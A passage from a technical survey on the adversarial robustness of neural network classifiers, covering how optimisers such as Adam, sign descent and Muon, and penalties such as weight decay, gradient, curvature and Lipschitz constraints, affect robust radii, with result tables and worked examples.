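For a network with L layers, the boundaries are 1/L − 1 and 1/L − ½, so a constant learning rate is in the last regime whenever L is greater than two.

The reason is Adam's memory. The running average s can shrink by a factor of at most β₂ per step, and Gronich and Vardi proved that for α above the first boundary, the loss eventually falls by a factor of about √β₂ per step, whatever the schedule. With β₂ = 0.999, it halves about every 1,390 steps. Squared gradients then shrink about as fast as Adam forgets them. In the last regime, early gradients keep a lasting share of each running average, and the ratios between the averages of different parameters freeze. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a separate step size for each parameter. Its limit is a KKT point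 of the problem that minimises

½(√ω₁ θ₁² + √ω₂ θ₂² + …),

where ωⱼ is the limit of s/β₂ᵗ for parameter j. Since the weights depend on the early gradients, they can change with the starting point. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no single norm can describe Adam's limit in this regime.

The experiments in *Flavors of Margin* with three-layer ReLU networks agreed with this. The ℓ∞ margin was largest with α = −0.7 and smallest with α = −0.1 and α = 0. Setting ε to its usual 10⁻⁸ made little difference for most of training. It began to push the networks towards a larger ℓ2 margin only once the loss was below 10⁻⁷, and an ordinary training run may stop before then. Anyone who argues that Adam is robust or fragile because it maximises the ℓ∞ margin therefore needs to specify the learning-rate schedule and the length of training.

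### Which norms favour a robust network

The dataset with inputs along the coordinate axes allows a direct comparison of the norms. At d = 128, each class has 64 inputs. The class-average network, the thresholded network and a third network all fit them. The third network has 64 neurons per class and no biases. Each neuron has a weight of +w on 36 inputs of its own class, −w on the other 28, and zero on the inputs of the other class. The signs follow a Hadamard matrix, a grid of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, chosen so that each input activates 36 neurons. If an attacker lowers all 64 coordinates of a class equally, the effects through 28 positive and 28 negative weights cancel in each neuron, which leaves only the effect of lowering eight coordinates with positive weights.

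The table shows the parameter norm that each network needs for output margins of 1, with at most 128 neurons and the best scaling between layers. For Muon, the norm uses the largest absolute value of the thresholded network's biases.

| | Class-average | Mixed-sign | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm (gradient descent) | **1.7** | 2.2 | 16 |
| ℓ∞ norm (sign descent) | **0.037** | 0.050 | 1.0 |
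| ℓ1 norm (coordinate descent) | **9.5** | 101 | 278 |
| Largest spectral norm (Muon) | 1.0 | **0.47** | 3.4 |
| ℓ2 robust radius | 1 | at least 4.5 | 5.7 |

Only Muon's norm is smaller for a robust network than for the class-average one. It also guarantees some ℓ2 robustness, because the output of a fully connected ReLU network changes by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms for each unit of ℓ2 distance the input moves. With two layers and output margins of 1, a largest spectral norm of s guarantees a radius of at least 1/s². The best solution of Muon's max-margin problem therefore has a radius of at least 4.5 here, and no classifier can have a radius above 8 on every input. For larger datasets of the same kind, the guaranteed radius grows like √d.

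But Muon need not find the best solution. If the networks have no biases, the class-average network is also a KKT point of Muon's problem, with a radius of 1. If Muon starts from a scaled-down copy of this network, it only scales the network up, as gradient flow does.

The other norms are less promising. The thresholded network isn't a KKT point for the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, or for any weighted ℓ2 norm. Each of its neurons is active on one input, and increasing the neuron's bias increases that input's output margin. In all these norms, the KKT conditions rule out a negative bias when increasing it would increase the margin, but the thresholds need negative biases. The ℓ∞ problem also has a fragile KKT point, in which all parameters have the same absolute value. Each neuron's weights are positive on its own class and negative on the other, and its bias is positive. This network classifies exactly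 as a linear classifier with an ℓ2 robust radius of 1 would. Other KKT points in these norms may be robust, but convergence to a KKT point alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Image classifiers trained with different optimisers

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared three optimisers under ordinary training on seven image datasets: stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which is gradient descent on mini-batches), Adam, and RMSProp, which resembles Adam without its running average of gradients. They tried many learning rates for each, selected models by accuracy on held-out images, and averaged results over three runs. They turned off weight decay and, in the main experiments, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training.

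The attacks are from Croce and Hein. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the datasets, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Caltech101 contains images of objects in 101 categories, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean: SGD / Adam / RMSProp | Attacked: SGD / Adam / RMSProp |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2 / 90.7 / 90.5 | **21.3** / 13.9 / 14.0 |
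| CIFAR-100 | 59.8 / 61.1 / 60.4 | **5.6** / 2.5 / 3.5 |
| SVHN | 96.1 / 96.5 / 96.4 | **49.8** / 47.5 / 46.3 |
| Caltech101 | 70.8 / 72.3 / 73.8 | **27.9** / 22.0 / 1.9 |
| Imagenette | 89.4 / 89.8 / 89.8 | **14.3** / 6.2 / 6.2 |

SGD gave slightly lower clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy on all five, except that RMSProp was marginally more robust on CIFAR-100 for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.1. SGD still did not make the networks robust by the usual standard. For perturbations of 4/255, half the usual test size, all three CIFAR-10 networks had robust accuracy below 1%.

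Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because SGD also did better under random noise, which doesn't depend on gradients. On Imagenette at the second-highest noise level, the SGD network kept 67% accuracy, while the other two kept less than 30%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to frequencies in the images that the classifier doesn't need. They removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, and accuracy on the original test images barely fell. The training loss therefore barely constrains how a network responds to those components. Noise at the lowest frequencies harmed all the networks about equally, but noise at higher frequencies harmed those trained with Adam or RMSProp much more than the others.

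They explained how this could happen using a linear model trained on the square loss, with one frequency missing from the data. The gradient has no component at that frequency, so gradient descent leaves the corresponding weight at its starting value. Sign descent takes the sign of each pixel's gradient separately, which changes the relative sizes of the pixels' updates and introduces the missing frequency. The same thing happened in the earlier two-point example, where the data lay along (2, 1) but sign descent moved the weights along (1, 1). In a three-dimensional simulation, sign descent ended with an adversarial loss about 15% higher than gradient descent's.

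To connect this to deep networks, Ma and colleagues multiplied together bounds on each layer's sensitivity to its input. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest product on all seven datasets. But the product is only a loose bound on the whole network's sensitivity, and it doesn't track robustness closely. On CIFAR-100, Adam's product was only 4% higher than SGD's, although Adam's robust accuracy in the table is less than half of SGD's.

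The results agree with the linear theory for the attacks tested. The theory favours gradient descent over sign descent against ℓ2 attacks, and in the earlier linear examples gradient descent also did better against ℓ∞ attacks. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had found the same ranking in both norms on a learning problem that Ashia Wilson and colleagues constructed in 2017. The theory also predicts, less obviously, that sign-like methods should do best against ℓ1 attacks, but Ma and colleagues tested only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

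Muon's advantage under ordinary training has so far appeared mainly on corrupted inputs. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet and tested them on corrupted images. Networks trained with Muon were more accurate than those trained with Adam or SGD, and simple classifiers trained on their internal values had larger output margins at nearly every layer. Neither measurement gives the distance to the decision boundary, because corruptions are not chosen to fool the network and a classifier with a large output margin can still be highly sensitive to changes in the input.

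Second-order methods, which rescale the gradient using estimates of the loss's curvature, may reach a more robust boundary sooner. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) compared Adam with and without one such method, KFAC, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Robust accuracy kept rising long after clean accuracy had levelled off, and it rose much faster with KFAC. This suggests that some fragility comes from incomplete training, as one would expect from the slow convergence of linear classifiers. The CIFAR-10 experiment used only Adam, so whether KFAC also helps there is untested.

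Tsilivis and colleagues found in *The Price of Implicit Bias* that the choice of optimiser also affects training on perturbed inputs. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same for Muon in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*.

### Can another optimiser escape feature averaging?

There seems to be no published proof that any optimiser reaches a robust ReLU network on the clustered data where gradient descent fails, if the inputs, labels and activation function stay the same. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result. It studies a two-layer ReLU network on three Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, two labelled +1 and one labelled −1. With gradient flow, every neuron with a positive output weight ends up pointing along (1, 0), the average direction of the two positive clusters, and the decision boundary is a straight line. With sign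 descent, these neurons split between (1, 1) and (1, −1), one direction for each positive cluster, and the boundary bends around the negative cluster.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared the boundaries' test errors and did not prove a robust radius, but their formulas give one for the cluster centres. In their simulation, the positive centres are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3) and the negative centre is at (−0.375, 0). The smallest ℓ2 distance from a centre to the boundary is 0.23 for gradient descent and 0.31 for sign descent, and the largest possible for any boundary is 0.34. Sign descent is therefore more robust here, even though the linear theory favours gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks.

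This setting is much easier than the one in which gradient descent provably fails. It has two positive clusters instead of many, so averaging reduces robustness by only a constant factor. The proof also assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss, which makes every example count equally throughout training. Sign descent treats each coordinate separately, so rotating the clusters could change the result. In the earlier two-neuron example, sign descent made the neurons more alike.

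Ruan and colleagues prove a related theorem for Muon in a one-layer model where each class has its own feature and shares another with a group of classes. Muon learns the two kinds of feature more evenly than Adam or gradient descent, and achieves a larger output margin at the same training loss. In that model, learning the class-specific features helps the network fit the labels, whereas in the clustered data the average already fits them.

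To prove that an optimiser escapes gradient descent's bias towards fragile networks, one would have to show that it reaches an accurate, robust network from ordinary small random weights in a reasonable number of steps. With k clusters in d dimensions, the network's ℓ2 robust radius would have to be of order √d, whereas gradient descent gives at most √(d/k), up to a constant factor, when the classes are balanced. For Muon, the proof would also have to track the weights during training, because its max-margin problem can have both robust and fragile KKT points. A convincing counterexample would show that random starting weights lead to averaging with substantial probability. The shrunken class-average network doesn't show this, because random initialisation almost never produces it exactly.

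For Muon, the outcome may depend on the first few steps. Muon's updates can separate neurons only while those neurons respond to different examples, and in the analysis of gradient descent by Li and colleagues, all the neurons for a class soon respond to all of that class's clusters. Mini-batches could also affect the outcome, since Li, Tang and Zou showed that they can change the limit of steepest descent even in linear classifiers.

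## Penalising large weights or sensitivity to the input

Adding a penalty to the objective can favour a small norm directly, whereas the choice of optimiser does so only indirectly. Training then minimises L(θ) + λR(θ) instead of the loss L(θ) alone. R measures something unwanted, such as the size of the parameters or the network's sensitivity to its input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

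### Weight decay

The most common penalty is weight decay, which uses R(θ) = ‖θ‖₂². In gradient descent, it shrinks every parameter by the same small fraction at each step. Smaller weights might make a network less sensitive to its input and therefore more robust.

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018), however, proves that as the penalty strength λ shrinks to zero, the normalised margin of the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest margin that any parameters can achieve. A very weak penalty therefore selects a solution to the same max-margin problem that describes gradient descent without a penalty. The theorem covers homogeneous networks of any depth, trained with the logistic loss on data that the network can separate.

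Let C be the squared weight norm that a two-layer network needs for output margins of 1. Scaling the margins up to q multiplies the squared norm by q, so the average penalised loss is about e^(−q) + λCq. This is lowest at q = ln(1/(λC)), where it equals λC(1 + ln(1/(λC))). For small λ that is nearly proportional to C, so the network with the smallest C has the lowest penalised loss.

The penalised minimiser approaches a true optimum, not just a KKT point. This does not help on the nearly orthogonal data that Vardi and colleagues studied, because every optimum is also a KKT point and therefore fragile.

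The dataset with d inputs of length √d along the coordinate axes shows how strong the preference is. For a neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weight v, the smallest squared norm after rescaling between the layers is 2|v|√(‖w‖² + b²). Adding this up over the neurons gives C for the three networks introduced earlier. (The values are a direct calculation, not a published result.)

| | Thresholded | Zero-bias | Class-average |
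|---|---|---|---|
| C at d = 100 | 204 | 20 | 2.83 |
| C at d = 100, biases unpenalised | 40 | 20 | 2.83 |
| C at d = 10,000 | 20,004 | 200 | 2.83 |
| ℓ2 robust radius at d = 100 | 5 | 1.40 | 1 |

The penalty ranks the two networks in the wrong order. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 100, the lowest penalised loss is about 0.0019 for the thresholded network and 0.00004 for the class-average one. Exempting the biases from the penalty reduces the thresholded network's loss to a fifth of that value but doesn't change the order.

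A stronger penalty doesn't change this either, because the minimum of the loss plus λCq increases with C for every λ. With the logistic loss and λ = 0.01, shrinking the thresholded network to zero minimises this sum, while the class-average network still fits the data.

A network can be robust with a smaller C. At d = 128, the mixed-sign network from the previous section has a C of 5.0 and a robust radius of at least 4.5. But its C is still larger than the fragile network's 2.83, so weight decay penalises it more.

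On other data, weight decay may help. Wei and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for the label +1 and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for the label −1, and all other coordinates are random signs. The two patterns of each class are opposites, so their average is zero and a neuron shared between them is useless. Four neurons can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which has a robust radius of 0.71, the largest possible. Wei and colleagues did not study robustness, but they proved that the penalised minimiser becomes accurate on new inputs with a number of examples proportional to d, whereas a network in the NTK regime needs on the order of d².

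They also proved that training can reach the penalised minimum in a polynomial number of steps. The proof requires an infinitely wide two-layer network with a differentiable activation function, and a form of gradient descent that keeps replacing a tiny fraction of the neurons with random ones. If the result extended to ReLU, it would only make it more certain that training on nearly orthogonal data reaches the fragile solution.

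### Penalising the input gradient

A more direct approach is to penalise the network's sensitivity to its input. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on an example as a function of the input. A small perturbation δ changes it by about ∇ℓ(x)·δ. For perturbations of size r, the largest such change is r‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ in ℓ2 and r‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ in ℓ∞. If the answer flips when the loss reaches t, which is ln 2 for the logistic loss, the robust radius is roughly

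(t − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

with the ℓ2 norm of the gradient for ℓ2 perturbations and its ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations. A smaller gradient therefore suggests a larger radius.

Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced a penalty on this gradient in 1992 to improve accuracy on new inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. They minimised the cross-entropy plus λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. The penalised networks held up well against perturbations made for other networks, and at large perturbation sizes they generally did better than networks trained on single-step attacks. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, even though the main test used the weak single-step method.

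A weakness of this penalty is that a network can reduce it by scaling up its outputs, which can also cause gradient masking. With the logistic loss, multiplying all outputs by 10 raises a margin of 1 to 10 and makes the gradient of the loss about 590 times smaller. The formula above would then give a radius over a thousand times as large.

Penalising the Jacobian avoids this, because inflating the logits increases the penalty. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of all the logits with respect to the input coordinates, and the penalty is the sum of its squared entries, ‖J‖²_F. For an ℓ2 perturbation, the difference between two logits changes at a rate of at most √2‖J‖_F, so a logit margin of m gives an estimated radius of at least m/(√2‖J‖_F). Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, but a random combination of the logits gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty from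 a single pass.

*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) reports that penalising the Jacobian norm keeps test accuracy while improving resistance to random and adversarial perturbations. In its MNIST experiments, weight decay alone reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 4.6. That reduction by itself is weak evidence of greater robustness, since weight decay also shrinks the logits and their margins.

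The best results for a gradient penalty come from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, starting from an already trained network, and minimised

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 is the number that divides the pixel values before they enter the network. The second term is thus 1.2 times the first-order estimate of how much an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255 can raise the loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, and the cost in passes through the network per training batch. The last row is for adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs, here made with three PGD steps.

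| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 8 |

The penalised network was trained only on unperturbed images, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 was within five points of an adversarially trained network's. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 brought robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Gradient masking seems unlikely to explain the robustness, since AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients and accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbations grew.

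The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues pushed the gradient to concentrate on the edges in the image without penalising its norm. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.0%, compared with zero for ordinary training.

### A small gradient at the data and a large one nearby

The success on ImageNet depended on a smooth activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that differed only in their activation functions. One used ReLU and another GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU but has a slope of ½ at zero. These are the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy at 4/255, in per cent.

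| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |

They attribute the failure to the gradient of a ReLU network not being differentiable, which may prevent gradient descent on the penalty from working. The worked example suggests another reason. The gradient at a training input, like the earlier distance estimates, leaves out the neurons of the zero-bias network that are exactly at their thresholds. Raising the coordinates of the other class by any amount, however small, switches on 50 of these neurons, which increases the length of the output gradient from 0.1 to 0.71.

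With GELU, a neuron at its threshold contributes half its slope. The table shows the resulting distance estimates alongside the earlier ones for ReLU, with the same weights at d = 100.

| | Thresholded | Zero-bias | Class-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with ReLU | 5 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Estimate with GELU | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| True radius with ReLU | 5 | 1.40 | 1 |

Only the GELU estimates are in the right order, so a gradient penalty would favour the thresholded network over the other two at equal margins.

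Smoothness reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A smooth network can be flat within 0.001 of every training input and change its answer just outside, so its gradient penalty is zero but its robust radius is close to 0.001. Averaging the gradient over many more inputs wouldn't rule this out. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, point out that a function can fit the data exactly while its average squared gradient over the whole input distribution is exponentially small. The largest gradient along a perturbation's path, rather than the average gradient, limits the perturbation's effect.

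Another objection, from *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024), is that the usual penalty smooths the network's response for one class at a time, which can leave in place fragile patterns specific to that class. The resulting robustness may then be partly spurious.

### Penalising curvature

The curvature of the loss measures how quickly its gradient changes as the input changes. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues noticed that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature, and asked whether reducing it directly would also make networks robust.

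They approximated the loss near x by a quadratic function. Let g be its gradient, ν its largest curvature in any direction, and c = t − ℓ(x) the amount by which the loss must rise to flip the answer. Under this approximation, the ℓ2 robust radius is at least

(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

When the curvature ν is zero, the bound becomes c/‖g‖, the first-order estimate. When the gradient g is zero, the bound becomes √(2c/ν), so curvature alone can make a network fragile. For c = 1 and ν = 100, reducing ‖g‖ from 1 to 0 raises the bound only from 0.13 to 0.14.

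The matrix of second derivatives, H, has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore penalised

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²,

which approximates ‖Hz‖² for a direction z and a small step h. Each direction requires one more gradient, so they concentrated on directions in which they expected high curvature. The finite step is important for ReLU networks. Their outputs are piecewise linear, so the second derivative of the output is zero almost everywhere, but a step of length h can cross a neuron's threshold and reveal the change in gradient.

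The direction of the step also matters. In the zero-bias network, the gradient at input i is nonzero only in coordinate i, so a step along it switches on no other neuron. A step in a random direction would switch on about half of the others.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent.

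| Network | Ordinary | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 36.3 | 79.4 / 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | 94.6 / 0.0 | 83.1 / 41.4 | 87.3 / 45.8 |

The penalty accounts for most of the robustness that adversarial training achieves. AutoAttack would probably give lower figures, as it did for most of the defences that Croce and Hein re-examined. However, low curvature tends to make weak attacks more reliable. An ordinary network's accuracy at 4/255 was 38.0% under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After extra training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

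Low curvature isn't sufficient for robustness. A linear classifier's output has no curvature, so a penalty on the output's curvature would not affect the classifier. Yet no linear classifier is robust in the worked example.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes a bound on the curvature of the whole network, layer by layer, instead of measuring curvature at the training inputs. The bound yields certified radii, and training can penalise it directly. The method requires a smooth activation function, because the slope of a ReLU jumps, so its curvature has no finite bound.

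### Lipschitz networks

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the most that its output can change per unit of distance that the input moves. It applies across the whole input space, so bounding it limits sensitivity around the data points as well as at them. If the logits have a Lipschitz constant of K in ℓ2 and the largest logit exceeds the next by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2K) can change the predicted class. For a single output, the factor √2 disappears, as in the certified bound introduced earlier.

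A large margin says little about a network's robustness unless its Lipschitz constant is known. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, yet shifting the image by a distance of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a far smaller margin on the same image, but its prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.24.

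Finding the exact constant of a deep network is hard, so most methods use the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices W, as in the earlier guarantee for Muon. This product is usually far too pessimistic for an ordinary network, which is why training has to keep it small. There are three ways to do that:

- A penalty such as (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²_F pushes every layer towards an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the length of a vector unchanged. The layers end up only approximately orthogonal, so the constraint isn't strict.
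- A parameterisation computes W from unconstrained parameters by a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. Gradient descent then runs as usual, but each training step has to evaluate the formula for every layer.
- A modified optimiser starts from orthogonal matrices and moves only along the set of such matrices.

Training also has to encourage large margins, since a network with a small Lipschitz constant K has small certified radii if its margins m are small too. A typical loss is max(0, √2Kε − m), which is zero once the certified radius reaches ε.

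In the worked example, this changes which network is best. With output margins of 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms is 2 for the thresholded network, 1 for the class-average network and, at d = 128, 0.22 for the mixed-sign network. If both layers are limited to a spectral norm of 1 and the loss is max(0, 4 − q), the class-average network can reach a margin of only 1, so its loss is 3 on every example, while the mixed-sign network can reach 4.5, so its loss is zero. Any network with zero loss under this constraint has a robust radius of at least 4, so every minimiser is robust.

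The thresholded network scores badly on this measure, though its true radius is the largest of the three. Its product is high because all the neurons are active at once on some distant inputs. The constraint therefore excludes some robust networks along with the fragile ones.

A weak penalty can have a similar effect to a hard constraint. Wei and colleagues proved their theorem for any norm of the parameters, not only ℓ2. With the norm from Muon's max-margin problem, the penalised minimiser approaches that problem's best solution as λ shrinks, and this solution has a radius of at least 4.5 at d = 128. Changing the norm in the penalty therefore reverses the conclusion about weight decay, at least for the minimiser.

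### Certified results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) appears to report the strongest published certificates for Lipschitz networks. A modified version of Adam keeps the network's weight matrices orthogonal, adding at most five matrix multiplications per update when the steps are small. The network uses shifts of the image in place of convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution that acts on each channel separately and wraps the image around at its edges preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, up to sign.

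The table gives their highest certified accuracies in per cent for ℓ2 perturbations. The largest size, 108/255, is about 0.42, slightly below the usual test size of 0.5.

| Data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The CIFAR networks have 512 million parameters, and their training data included extra images from a generative model. The best earlier CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, BRONet from 2025, had 68 million parameters and reached 87.2% clean accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in clean accuracy, while certified accuracy at larger radii has improved slowly.

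ImageNet remains much harder. A network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Another network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, where the previous best certified accuracy in the comparison was 14.2%. No future attack can reduce the certified accuracies if the software computes the certificates correctly.

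That condition can fail. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found serious flaws in the reference code for one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. A common procedure for computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses in training, is another source of error.

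The constraint also limits the choice of architecture. The attention layers in standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, mentioned earlier, estimates how many parameters a network needs to fit its data smoothly. For n examples in d dimensions and a network with p parameters, fitting noisy labels requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about

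√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise. The inputs here have a length of about 1. Merely fitting the labels takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes roughly nd.

The proof starts from isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which the values of any function with a small Lipschitz constant K concentrate tightly around their average. Such a function can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so the chance that one fixed function fits n random labels is about e^(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the law.

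The estimate is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke built a smooth function that fits the data by placing a small bump around each training input, and it needs only n(d + 1) parameters. In what they call a highly speculative discussion, they also applied the law to ImageNet and estimated that a robust network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The largest LipNeXt network has 2 × 10⁹ parameters, which is below that range.

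The law's main conditions are that the parameters are not extremely large, the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry or is a mixture of distributions that do, and the labels contain noise that the network fits. The law therefore does not apply if a penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest that early stopping could have the same effect.

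Later work has relaxed the first two conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers more general input distributions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) adds, among other cases, networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer ReLU networks. It proves that with m neurons, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. In the proof, each neuron puts a crease in the output along its threshold. Creases in different places can't cancel, so a small Lipschitz constant limits each crease, however large the original weights were. Bubeck and Sellke found a counterexample showing that the limit on parameter size is necessary for three-layer networks.

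### What is proved about training with a penalty

A robust minimiser is only useful if training finds it. The proofs so far cover the following.

| Penalty | Is the minimiser robust? | Does training reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | No, on nearly orthogonal data with a very weak penalty | Proved for infinitely wide networks with differentiable activations and added noise |
| Input gradient, Jacobian or curvature at the data | Not guaranteed | No proof |
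| Lipschitz constraint with a required margin | Yes, if the network can reach the margin on every example | No proof |

No one seems to have published a proof that gradient descent with any of these penalties finds a robust ReLU network on the clustered data where plain gradient descent fails. Lipschitz networks don't need such a proof in practice, because anyone can check whether training succeeded by computing the network's certificates afterwards.

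Such a proof would have to depend on the starting point, because of a symmetry in the worked example. Swapping two coordinates of the same class only reorders the training examples, and the loss and all the penalties above, averaged over any random directions they use, treat those coordinates alike. If every neuron starts with equal weights on all the coordinates of a class, as in the class-average network, gradient flow therefore keeps those weights equal. The output then depends only on the sum of the coordinates in each class. No such classifier can have an ℓ2 robust radius above 1 on every input, whichever penalty is used, whereas the best possible radius at d = 100 is 7.1.

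Random initial weights break this symmetry, so the argument doesn't rule out success in ordinary training. But if the first steps turn all the neurons of a class towards nearly the same average, as in the analysis by Li and colleagues, a penalty has to amplify the small differences that remain. It is unknown whether any penalty does this fast enough.

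## Seeking flat minima, large steps and added noise

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Researchers have long suspected that networks at flat minima are also robust to small changes to their inputs. If so, a training method that favours flat minima could improve robustness without explicitly penalising input sensitivity.

### Trading a change of input for a change of weights

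A neuron with weight vector w responds to an input x through the product w·x. Changing the input by δ adds w·δ to that product, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δ·x. The weight change

Δ = (w·δ)x / ‖x‖²

therefore has exactly the same effect on this input as δ. Its length is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. If ‖x‖ = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, a weight change no longer than 0.05 can imitate any input change of length 1. The same works for a whole first layer with weight matrix W, because Δ = (Wδ)xᵀ/‖x‖² imitates δ for all its neurons at once.

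A flat minimum can guarantee some robustness to input changes. Suppose the total logistic loss stays below ln 2 under every change of size ρ or less to the first layer's weight matrix W. Then no input change shorter than ρ‖x‖/‖W‖ can flip the network's answer on a training example x, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W.

In practice, flatness usually means low curvature at a single point, which gives much less. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, proved that

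‖∇ₓN(x)‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W N(x)‖.

For a network that fits its data exactly under the square loss, the sum of the loss's curvatures equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. A flat minimum therefore has small input gradients at the training inputs, provided that the first-layer weights W are not large and the inputs are not small. The condition on W matters because doubling a two-layer ReLU network's first-layer weights and biases and halving its output weights quarters the curvature with respect to the first layer without changing the network's outputs. Small input gradients at the training inputs also don't rule out large ones nearby, as in the zero-bias network.

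The worked example with d = 100 shows how much depends on the measure of flatness. The table uses half the squared error, averaged over the examples, and scales the layers to make each curvature as small as possible. (These are direct calculations, with the slope of a ReLU at its threshold taken as zero.)

| | Thresholded | Class-average |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Largest curvature | 0.20 | 1.73 |
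| ℓ2 robust radius | 5 | 1 |

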